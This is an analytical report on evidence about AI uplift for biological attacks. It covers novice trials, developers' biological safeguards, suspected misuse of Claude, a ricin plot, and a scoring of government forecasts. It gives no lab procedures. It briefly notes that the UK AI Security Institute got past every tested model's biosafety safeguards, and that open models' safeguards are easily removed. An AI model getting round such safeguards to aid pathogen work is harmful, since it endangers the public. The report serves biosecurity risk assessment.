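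Developers' later trials found larger effects. In early 2025, Anthropic set 80% as the score at which it would consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet to add substantially to the risk of catastrophic misuse. CSIS reports that one Anthropic employee scored 91%, though the average was below 80%. In a later written virology task, biologists with doctorates scored about twice as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial with 33 biologists, the average score was 0.64 out of 1 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 without it, and even the best plans were not fully workable. These trials were small, and the company tested its own models and decided what counted as dangerous.

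*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), a larger study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both groups worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with language models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the two were compared.

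Oddly, the models often did better alone than when novices used them. The novices may have asked poor questions or overruled correct answers. For problems that can be solved entirely on a computer, an attacker could avoid this by copying the model's answer.

The UK AI Security Institute got a similar result for laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds differ from success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the group with models succeeded, which is 2.7 times the rate. The institute also had laboratories test some protocols written by models, and confirmed that they were feasible. This removes one doubt about trials on paper, that a protocol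 could get a good grade just by looking right.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Until 2026, the public evidence from laboratories consisted of pilot studies with ten or fewer participants. In one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a human protein, half of them using an OpenAI model. The group was far too small to show whether the model helped.

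The first large trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. It is probably the one whose results were still pending when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was written. The trial placed 153 people with almost no laboratory experience in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without any AI. Participants were taught only safety and, before the random assignment, how to use a language model.

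The tasks were a proxy for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| The same, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
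| The same, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main question, the models made no detectable difference, but there were only nine successes in total. The confidence interval runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

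Some results suggested a modest benefit. The group with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step than in the other group. Those 21 results are not independent evidence, because the steps come in sequence and a person who gets ahead early is counted again at each later one. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The upper end of the range still makes a fivefold or tenfold effect from those models unlikely.

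More than half of the beginners in the internet group taught themselves to grow human cells, which biologists usually learn from a mentor, and five completed all three core tasks without any AI. Tacit knowledge, at least for growing cells, seems to be a weaker barrier than was assumed in many reassuring assessments.

The participants also had advantages that an attacker would lack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. The trial therefore covers only part of the laboratory stage of an attack.

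In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a large gain in the laboratory to produce a smaller increase in real-world risk. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold gain, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Nobody has measured this relationship, and the same forecasters had just overestimated the result of the completed trial.

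### Why gains on paper can vanish at the bench

Findings of a fourfold gain on computer tasks and no detectable gain in the laboratory can both be correct. Laboratory attempts usually fail at the hardest step, so help with an easier step hardly changes the overall success rate. For example, if a model raises success at growing cells from 55% to 69%, as it may have done in the trial, but only one person in ten gets past the next step with or without it, overall success rises from 5.5% to 6.9%. A trial would need more than 4,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. A grader reading the same people's written plans would easily notice the better section on growing cells.

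The mid-2025 models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they were weakest on the DNA task, where the novices most needed help, and often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The people using them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group did, and were right about as often. The novices mostly couldn't catch the models' errors, though an expert might have. This may be why the same models do so much better in tests that experts write.

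Tacit knowledge may also have played a part. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to language models came to think them less useful, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The evidence is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link. The institute's finding might mean only that determined people both ask more questions and do better work. The institute said it hoped to publish more of these results, and figures for a comparison group would make them much easier to interpret.

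The laboratory trial could easily understate what AI can do now. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a picture, although the models had just become good at reading pictures. The strongest models of late 2026 are also well ahead of those in the trial, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst case. The trial also did not cover people with some training. Apparently nobody had published a controlled laboratory trial of experienced biologists by spring 2026, though experienced biologists would make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back.

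### What developers restricted

AI companies began to tighten their biological safeguards before results from any of the larger trials were published. In February 2025, according to CSIS, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic introduced precautions for Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI introduced its own for ChatGPT Agent in July. Anthropic's were narrowly aimed at stopping the model from helping with certain tasks related to CBRN weapons.

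The restrictions of 2026 go further than earlier ones and respond to a different worry, that models could help sophisticated users with dangerous research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's tests had shown its 2025 models to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully give such help. The safeguards on those models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models, so it launched Claude Fable 5 with limits on a wide range of biological questions that have both good and harmful uses.

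These limits hinder legitimate scientists. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably tell a person's intent from a technical question, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. In November 2026 it announced its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it described as one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while biomedical organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic says that other developers have taken similar steps.

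The UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every AI system it has tested. Its experts took about ten minutes to get past one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

A determined person could also switch to an open model, whose safeguards are easy to remove. In December 2025 the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in his company's biological safety tests. If the gap is still a matter of months, strict safeguards on the leading models delay wide access to a dangerous capability by about that long.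 The delay is useful if governments use it, for example to improve screening of DNA orders.

Researchers had just used AI to design working bacterial viruses when Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. The team worked with the software's suppliers to fix it, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team didn't make any of the proteins to test whether they worked.

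### Suspicious research on Claude

As of early December 2026, no completed AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known. The public record does contain some research with unclear aims and at least one alleged plot.

In a September report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists in countries where it doesn't offer its service used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Three cases concerned viruses, including bird flu, and two concerned toxins and venoms. Several had links to state programmes, and one proposal was for work at a military research institute. Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It banned the accounts and withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

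Claude's help varied a lot. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but only with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged this help to be mostly clerical. In another case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the project was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. They also allowed most of the work on toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

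Outside experts who read the report before publication drew firmer conclusions than the company did. In Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Jacob Klein, who leads the Anthropic team that found the cases, told the newspaper, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein's account is safer to rely on because the published details fit vaccine research as well as weapons research.

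Outsiders cannot check the cases without knowing who was involved. Anthropic also had its own reasons to stress foreign misuse, since the same report accuses several Chinese competitors of copying its models. But it included facts that make the cases less alarming. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presented the five cases as evidence that such institutions want to use American models for sensitive research, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

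All five involve trained scientists with institutional support. They are therefore relevant to concerns about state programmes, but hardly relevant to the concerns about lone beginners that motivated most of the trials.

### The ricin case in India

In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested three men, and in May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency charged them with conspiring to carry out a mass poisoning on behalf of Islamic State, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026). Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) reports that the alleged plot involved the toxin ricin and that one of the men, a doctor, allegedly turned his home into a secret laboratory. These were accusations by investigators, not findings of a court.

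The link to AI is weaker still. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, treats the case as an early example of a plotter using a chatbot, because the doctor reportedly researched chemicals and suppliers with ChatGPT. Her source is Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), a digest of Indian press reports on the investigation. Software generated the digest in about 20 minutes, nobody edited it, and Indago tells readers to verify critical details themselves.

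Even if the claim is true, the chatbot may not have made a difference. The doctor had a medical degree, also used ordinary search engines, and allegedly received detailed instructions from a handler abroad. According to Indago, he had not managed to isolate any ricin when the police stopped him.

Plots like this also predate chatbots. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, or nearly one a year, none of which caused mass casualties. As chatbots replace search engines, more plotters will have used one, whether or not it helped them. A rise in the number of plots, or in how far they get, would be much better evidence of uplift than a plotter's use of a chatbot.

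### How much the lack of an attack shows

Serious biological attacks are so rare that a few years without one provide little evidence about the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without AI the world would see one mass-casualty biological attack every 50 years on average. The chance of seeing none in three years would be about 94%. It would be about 89% if AI had doubled the risk, and about 55% if AI had made attacks ten times as likely. The lack of an attack is therefore some evidence against the most extreme claims about AI, but almost none against moderate ones.

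Three years also overstates the time attackers have had. Models that outperform most virologists at troubleshooting have existed only since 2025, and an attacker who started with one might still be working, since eight weeks of four-hour daily sessions with good equipment weren't enough for most people in the laboratory trial.

Failed and interrupted attempts would be more informative than successful attacks because there should be many more of them, but the public hears about only some. Police may keep a case secret, investigators may not ask whether a suspect used a chatbot, and a suspect who ran an open model at home would leave no record with any company.

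The companies published almost nothing on the subject until recently. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published any evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. The absence of such cases from the public record for most of the period since 2023 therefore reflects companies' disclosure practices more than their users' behavior.

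## Which projections can be checked, and how they did

Outsiders can check a projection if it describes the present or a period that has ended, if it defines the event clearly enough for people who disagree about AI to agree on whether it happened, and if public evidence can show whether it did.

US intelligence agencies do write statements that pass these tests. In March 2025 they judged that China's third aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, would likely be ready to enter service that year, and the Chinese navy commissioned it in November. Even a dated judgment can fail the second test. The *2024 Intelligence Community Annual Threat Assessment* stated that Nicolás Maduro was "unlikely to lose" Venezuela's presidential election that year. The electoral authority declared him the winner, but the opposition published polling-station tallies showing that he had lost heavily. The judgment was right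 if "lose" refers to the announced result and wrong if it refers to the votes. Most official statements about AI and biology are much vaguer than this.

### The verdicts

The verdicts below are as of early December 2026. "Borne out" means public evidence supports a statement as worded, even if the statement was very modest. "Overtaken" means a statement fitted the evidence when it appeared but no longer does.

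| Body and date | Statement | Horizon | Wording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, Oct 2023 | Generative AI can assemble knowledge for biological attacks | Present | "can" | Borne out |
| UK government, Oct 2023 | Supply chains hinder sophisticated physical attacks | To 2025 | Almost certain | Borne out |
| UK government, Oct 2023 | Other barriers, such as tacit knowledge, persist | To 2025 | "will" | Borne out |
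| UK government, Oct 2023 | Less skilled attackers carry out attacks that were beyond them | To 2025 | Almost certain | Borne out for hacking, not for biology |
| UK government, Oct 2023 | Open models won't overtake the commercial leaders | By 2025 | Overtaking highly unlikely | Borne out |
| UK government, Oct 2023 | Generative AI speeds up some converging technologies | To 2025 | Realistic possibility | Borne out only if all of 2025 counts |
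| UK government, Oct 2023 | Added risk from convergence comes later | Beyond 2025 | Likely | Not yet due |
| UK government, Oct 2023 | Generative AI speeds the fall of barriers | None | "could" | Cannot be checked |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Advances in biology lead to new biological threats | Mainly the next year | "could" | Cannot be checked |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, 2023 | Converging technologies produce unforeseen breakthroughs | None | Likely | Cannot be checked |
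| DHS, June 2024 | Wide access to advanced AI creates new risks of attack | None | "may" | Cannot be checked |
| DHS, June 2024 | Chemical and biological AI models become more accurate | None | "should" | Borne out on written tests |
| Callahan of DHS, May 2024 | Information from AI turns into physical threats | Three to five years | "probably" | Not yet due |
| Callahan of DHS, July 2024 | AI has not made creating such threats easier | Present | Flat | Overtaken for planning |
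| Trump administration, July 2025 | AI creates new pathways to dangerous pathogens | None | "could" | Cannot be checked |
| NSCEB staff, Jan 2024 | Language models don't significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon | Present | Flat | Overtaken |
| NSCEB, Apr 2025 | The US must act or risk falling behind | To April 2028 | "must" | Not yet due |
| National Academies, Mar 2025 | No available tool can design a new virus | Present | Flat | Overtaken |
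| National Academies, Mar 2025 | The same, for viruses that could cause a pandemic | Present | Flat | Borne out so far |
| International AI Safety Report, May 2024 | There is no clear current threat | Present | Flat | Overtaken |
| International AI Safety Report, Oct 2025 | AI helps users to develop biological weapons | "soon" | "could" | Cannot be checked |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, May 2024 | Attackers make pathogens without laboratory work of their own | "soon" | "may" | Cannot be checked |
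| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, July 2026 | Language models give meaningful guidance on engineering pathogens | Present | "can now" | Borne out for written advice |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, July 2026 | People with modest training write better weapons plans with AI | Present | Flat | Borne out |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, July 2026 | Redesigned proteins evade most screening and still work | Present | Flat | Not borne out |

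Ten of these 25 statements are at least partly correct. No evidence can settle another seven, six of which depend on the word "could" or "may".

All four overtaken statements were reassuring. They were definite claims about the present, so a few new results were enough to overturn them. Most of the warnings were only that something could happen, so no result could count against them. Counting failures therefore favors vague wording, and it doesn't show that the people who gave the warnings were better forecasters.

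### The harder verdicts

The NSCEB staff gave two reasons for their judgment of January 2024. The first, that chatbots offered nothing beyond the internet, no longer supports it, because people who used chatbots in later trials wrote better plans than people who had only the internet. The second, the need for hands-on training, held up in the one large laboratory trial, at least for models from mid-2025. Callahan's statement that AI had not made threats easier to create no longer holds for planning, but nobody has publicly shown that it is wrong about laboratory work.

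These statements had little evidence behind them even when they were new, which made a confident warning hard to justify. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, found that the existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency.

The National Academies found that no available tool could design a new virus. Scientists later did this with an existing model, but only after adapting it, so the finding counts as outdated rather than wrong from the start.

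One modest DHS projection, that chemical and biological models would become more accurate, came true. AI experts told Axios at the time that some of the models' errors might be hard to fix, or even central to how the models work. Language models have since come to score far higher than specialists on biology questions. The evidence of improvement is weaker for design tools, because most of their designs still fail in the laboratory.

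Only one statement fails outright, and it describes a published paper. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote that researchers had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that "each retained its function" while most screening programs missed them. But the researchers never made the proteins, so they couldn't know whether any worked.

Two bodies predicted surprises, a prediction that is hard to get wrong because almost anything can count as one. In their 2023 assessment, US intelligence agencies judged that converging technologies were likely to produce "potentially breakthrough technologies" that nobody could foresee by studying one field at a time. The UK government thought that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge. Neither body specified what kind of surprise to expect, so their predictions don't help anyone prepare for a particular one.

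### The UK forecast and the meaning of "to 2025"

The UK forecast deserves the closest look because it is the only one that gives both end dates and probabilities for statements relevant to biology. Its end date could be read as the start of 2025, 25 April 2025 (18 months after publication) or the end of 2025. The choice of date changes the verdict on two of the four statements below.

| Statement | Start of 2025 | 25 April 2025 | End of 2025 |
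|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chains remain an impediment | Borne out | Borne out | Borne out |
| Open models don't overtake the commercial leaders | Borne out | Borne out | Borne out |
| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks that were beyond them | Not clearly shown | Not clearly shown | Borne out |
| Generative AI speeds up a converging technology | Not clearly shown | Not clearly shown | Borne out, on a generous view |

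The supply-chain statement was so modest that it could hardly have been wrong. Officials would want to know whether supply chains stop most groups that try, which is a stronger claim. Public evidence can't show this because nobody outside government knows how many groups have tried. The large laboratory trial doesn't help either, because the researchers gave participants their materials.

That trial supports the government's expectation that other barriers would persist, since nearly all the novices failed with or without AI. The result also applies to the earlier end dates, because models were weaker then. This reasoning works only for projections that something will stay the same, because a projection that something will happen by a given date needs evidence from before that date.

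The judgment on open models was correct under every interpretation, but it is only partly reassuring. If open models trailed in biology by no more than the four to eight months that the UK AI Security Institute estimated overall, models about as good as o3 were free to download by the end of 2025.

The statement about less skilled attackers holds up best for hacking. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal who apparently couldn't write working malware without help had used its Claude model to build and sell ransomware. That report came after two of the three possible end dates. There is no comparable public case in biology, whichever end date is used. The government's 95% estimate therefore held up for attacks in general but remains unsupported for biological attacks.

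The UK forecast about convergence is the hardest to judge. The best evidence for it is the set of working bacterial viruses that scientists designed with AI and announced in September 2025, which counts only if the forecast ran to the end of that year. Even then, the study showed that something new was possible, not that biotechnology as a whole was moving faster. The best-known speed-up in the field, AlphaFold's prediction of protein structures, doesn't count because DeepMind released AlphaFold two years before the forecast. NSCEB was describing this speed-up when it wrote in its 2025 report that work which once took months or years "can now be done in a weekend".

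The companion statement, that added risk from convergence would likely come after 2025, has no end date. It could have failed only if the risk had arrived before the end of 2025, and the public record shows no sign of that. It can still come true, but no number of years without added risk would prove it wrong.

### Scoring the UK forecast

The Brier score measures the forecast's accuracy, with lower scores being better. The example below uses the midpoint of each probability range on the UK scale and assumes the forecast runs to the end of 2025. It also includes three dated judgments about AI in general, because few of the biological judgments have both a probability and an outcome.

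| Event | UK term | Probability used | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers release larger, better language models | Almost certain | 0.975 | Yes | 0.0006 |
| Supply chains remain an impediment | Almost certain | 0.975 | Yes | 0.0006 |
| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks that were beyond them | Almost certain | 0.975 | Yes | 0.0006 |
| An open model overtakes the commercial leaders | Highly unlikely | 0.15 | No | 0.0225 |
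| AI development slows down | Unlikely | 0.30 | No | 0.09 |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely | 0.30 | No | 0.09 |
| Generative AI speeds up some converging technologies | Realistic possibility | 0.45 | Yes, on a generous view | 0.30 |

The average score is 0.07, far better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If a stricter judge decided that no converging technology had sped up, the last score would fall to 0.20 and the average to 0.06. The government's score would improve slightly because it had put the chance of such a breakthrough below one half.

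If one of the "almost certain" statements had turned out wrong, the average would have risen from 0.07 to 0.21, nearly as bad as guessing. But most informed people already expected what those statements predicted.

Skill means doing better than a sensible person without special knowledge, so a low score alone doesn't show it. If such a person had given a 90% chance that better language models would appear, they would have scored 0.01, and the government's 0.0006 would have beaten that by less than 0.01. The gap would be much larger if the government had written that an AI model would "likely" outperform most virologists at troubleshooting experiments by the end of April 2025, while a typical expert put the chance at 10% (an invented figure). The government would have scored 0.12 and the expert 0.81. That gap of 0.69 is more than 70 times as large as the first, even though "likely" is a much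 weaker word than "almost certain", because forecasters gain most on questions where others are wrong.

Testing whether "almost certain" means 95% or more would also take many more forecasts. The government used the phrase ten times in Annex B, three of them for the claim that unexpected threats or risks would emerge. If events it called almost certain happened only 90% of the time, ten independent forecasts would still all come true 35% of the time, so a perfect record would prove little. That chance falls below 5% only with 29 or more forecasts.

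A projection that something "could" happen can't be given a Brier score, because it contains no probability to put into the formula. Readers can supply their own number, but the score then rates their interpretation rather than the analyst's forecast. If the event happens, a reader who took "could" to mean 5% scores 0.90, and one who took it to mean 60% scores 0.16. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, described a similar problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so their Brier scores for the same sentence would have ranged from 0.04 to 0.64.

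Intelligence analysts can forecast well when they give numerical probabilities. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their main fault was giving probabilities too close to 50%. Forecasting the misuse of AI is probably harder because there are few past cases to learn from, but the study is evidence that intelligence questions in general are not too uncertain for numerical forecasts.

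### How the seven cases compare

| Body | Usual wording on biological attacks | Horizon | Attackers most in view | Main public evidence | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | A mix of scale terms, "can" and "could" | To 2025 | Less skilled non-state actors | None cited in the forecast | To show leadership on AI risk without frightening people off AI |
| US intelligence agencies | "could" | Mainly the next year | States | None published | To protect sources and avoid missing a threat |
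| DHS and the White House | "may" and "could" | None | Any malign actor | Consultation | To set and justify policy |
| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | Scenarios and questions | Three years, for competition only | China | Interviews and industry figures | To persuade Congress to spend |
| National Academies | Flat claims about the present | None | None in particular | Published science | To reach agreement and protect research |
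| International AI Safety Report | Careful summaries of evidence | None | Mostly novices | Studies and company tests | To find words that many experts accept |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Flat claims, with some "may soon" | None | States and non-state actors | Few sources, several from OpenAI | To win attention and funding for biodefence |

Some of these incentives are visible in the documents. The UK government warned in its conclusions that "disproportionate public anxiety" could keep people from adopting generative AI and benefiting from it, so it had reasons to sound calm as well as worried. Nextgov reported that the DHS findings would help shape future policy and goals within the office that wrote them, so the office was describing both a threat and, in effect, its own future work. NSCEB asked for at least $15 billion over five years, mostly to draw private money into biotechnology.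 That may be why it wrote so much more about losing to China than about attacks.

Lack of knowledge can't be the only reason these projections leave out dates. NSCEB gave dates decades ahead for the benefits of biotechnology, but none for attacks. The U.S. Intelligence Community judged in 2026 that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, even though the secret intentions of a few people are at least as hard to observe as progress in AI.

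The evidence needed to test a projection depends on the attackers it concerns. Trials with novices are highly relevant to the UK forecast and the International AI Safety Report. They provide almost no evidence about the state programmes that dominate the US intelligence assessments, where the question is how much AI helps people who already have laboratories and training. A finding that AI helps novices little therefore doesn't contradict a warning about states.

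Agreement between these bodies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they often rely on the same few studies. In April 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued against early AI regulation in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*. It listed a RAND study, an OpenAI study and the NSCEB staff's judgment as reassuring findings. But the staff had cited the RAND study in support of their judgment, so ITIF was partly counting the same experiment twice. Worrying assessments share evidence too, since the International AI Safety Report and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense both cite the virology test.

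These bodies rarely say when they have changed their minds. The chair and vice chair of NSCEB did so on economic competition, writing in 2025 that they had believed the United States was still ahead "a little over a year ago" but now thought it was falling behind in key areas. None of the bodies reported a similar change of view on AI and biological attacks.

### Warning and prediction

It may be unfair to judge these documents as forecasts. The best defence of vague wording is that a warning is meant to make people act, and a successful warning prevents what it describes. Suppose the UK government had given a 30% chance of an AI-assisted biological attack by 2026, and ministers had responded by tightening DNA screening and stopping a plot. That forecast would have scored worse than one of 5%, even though it was far more useful.

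Numbers can mislead officials about rare disasters. A 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, enough to justify a lot of spending. But a minister who reads "highly unlikely" may dismiss the risk, while "could kill a million people" gets attention. An analyst with no good basis for choosing between 1% and 10% may also reasonably feel that publishing either figure would be claiming knowledge that nobody has.

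These are good reasons not to demand a single probability of an attack, but much weaker reasons for leaving out all other forecasts. Warnings defeat themselves mainly when they are about attacks, because a government can try to stop a plot, and the problem hardly applies to the steps that come before one. No warning in 2023 would have kept language models from passing a virology test in 2025, so a government could have forecast that step without changing the outcome. It could also have estimated the chance of an attack if nobody strengthened screening.

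An official can describe a rare disaster by stating its probability and its harm separately. For example, a writer can use the UK scale's "remote chance" and add that the harm would be enormous. Analysts who can't choose between 1% and 10% can give that range, which would still be more informative to a minister than "could".

A warning can include signs to watch for even if it gives no probability. In the foreword to its 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community describes its role as providing "early warnings and indicators" of changes in what adversaries want and can do, but it published no indicators with its warning about AI and biology. Other organisations had already tried to supply them. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, studied how AI and biotechnology were converging in early 2024 and proposed indicators to help the government spot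 threats. The National Academies committee listed four developments that should each prompt a new assessment.

A useful sign would have a threshold. For example, the UK government could have written in 2023 that it would consider the skill barrier to be falling fast if novices with a leading model completed a laboratory project at twice the rate of novices with only the internet. The 2025 laboratory trial would then have suggested that the barrier was not falling fast, though the trial was too small to settle the matter. Publishing this threshold would have revealed no secrets and given attackers no ideas, and officials would have known which experiment to fund.

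The National Academies committee had told people to watch for large datasets, but the AI-designed bacterial viruses appeared without them. The sign was badly chosen, but its failure showed which part of the committee's reasoning needed to change. The intelligence agencies published their sentence about "novel biological threats" both before and after that result, and nothing in the later version indicates whether the result had made them more worried.
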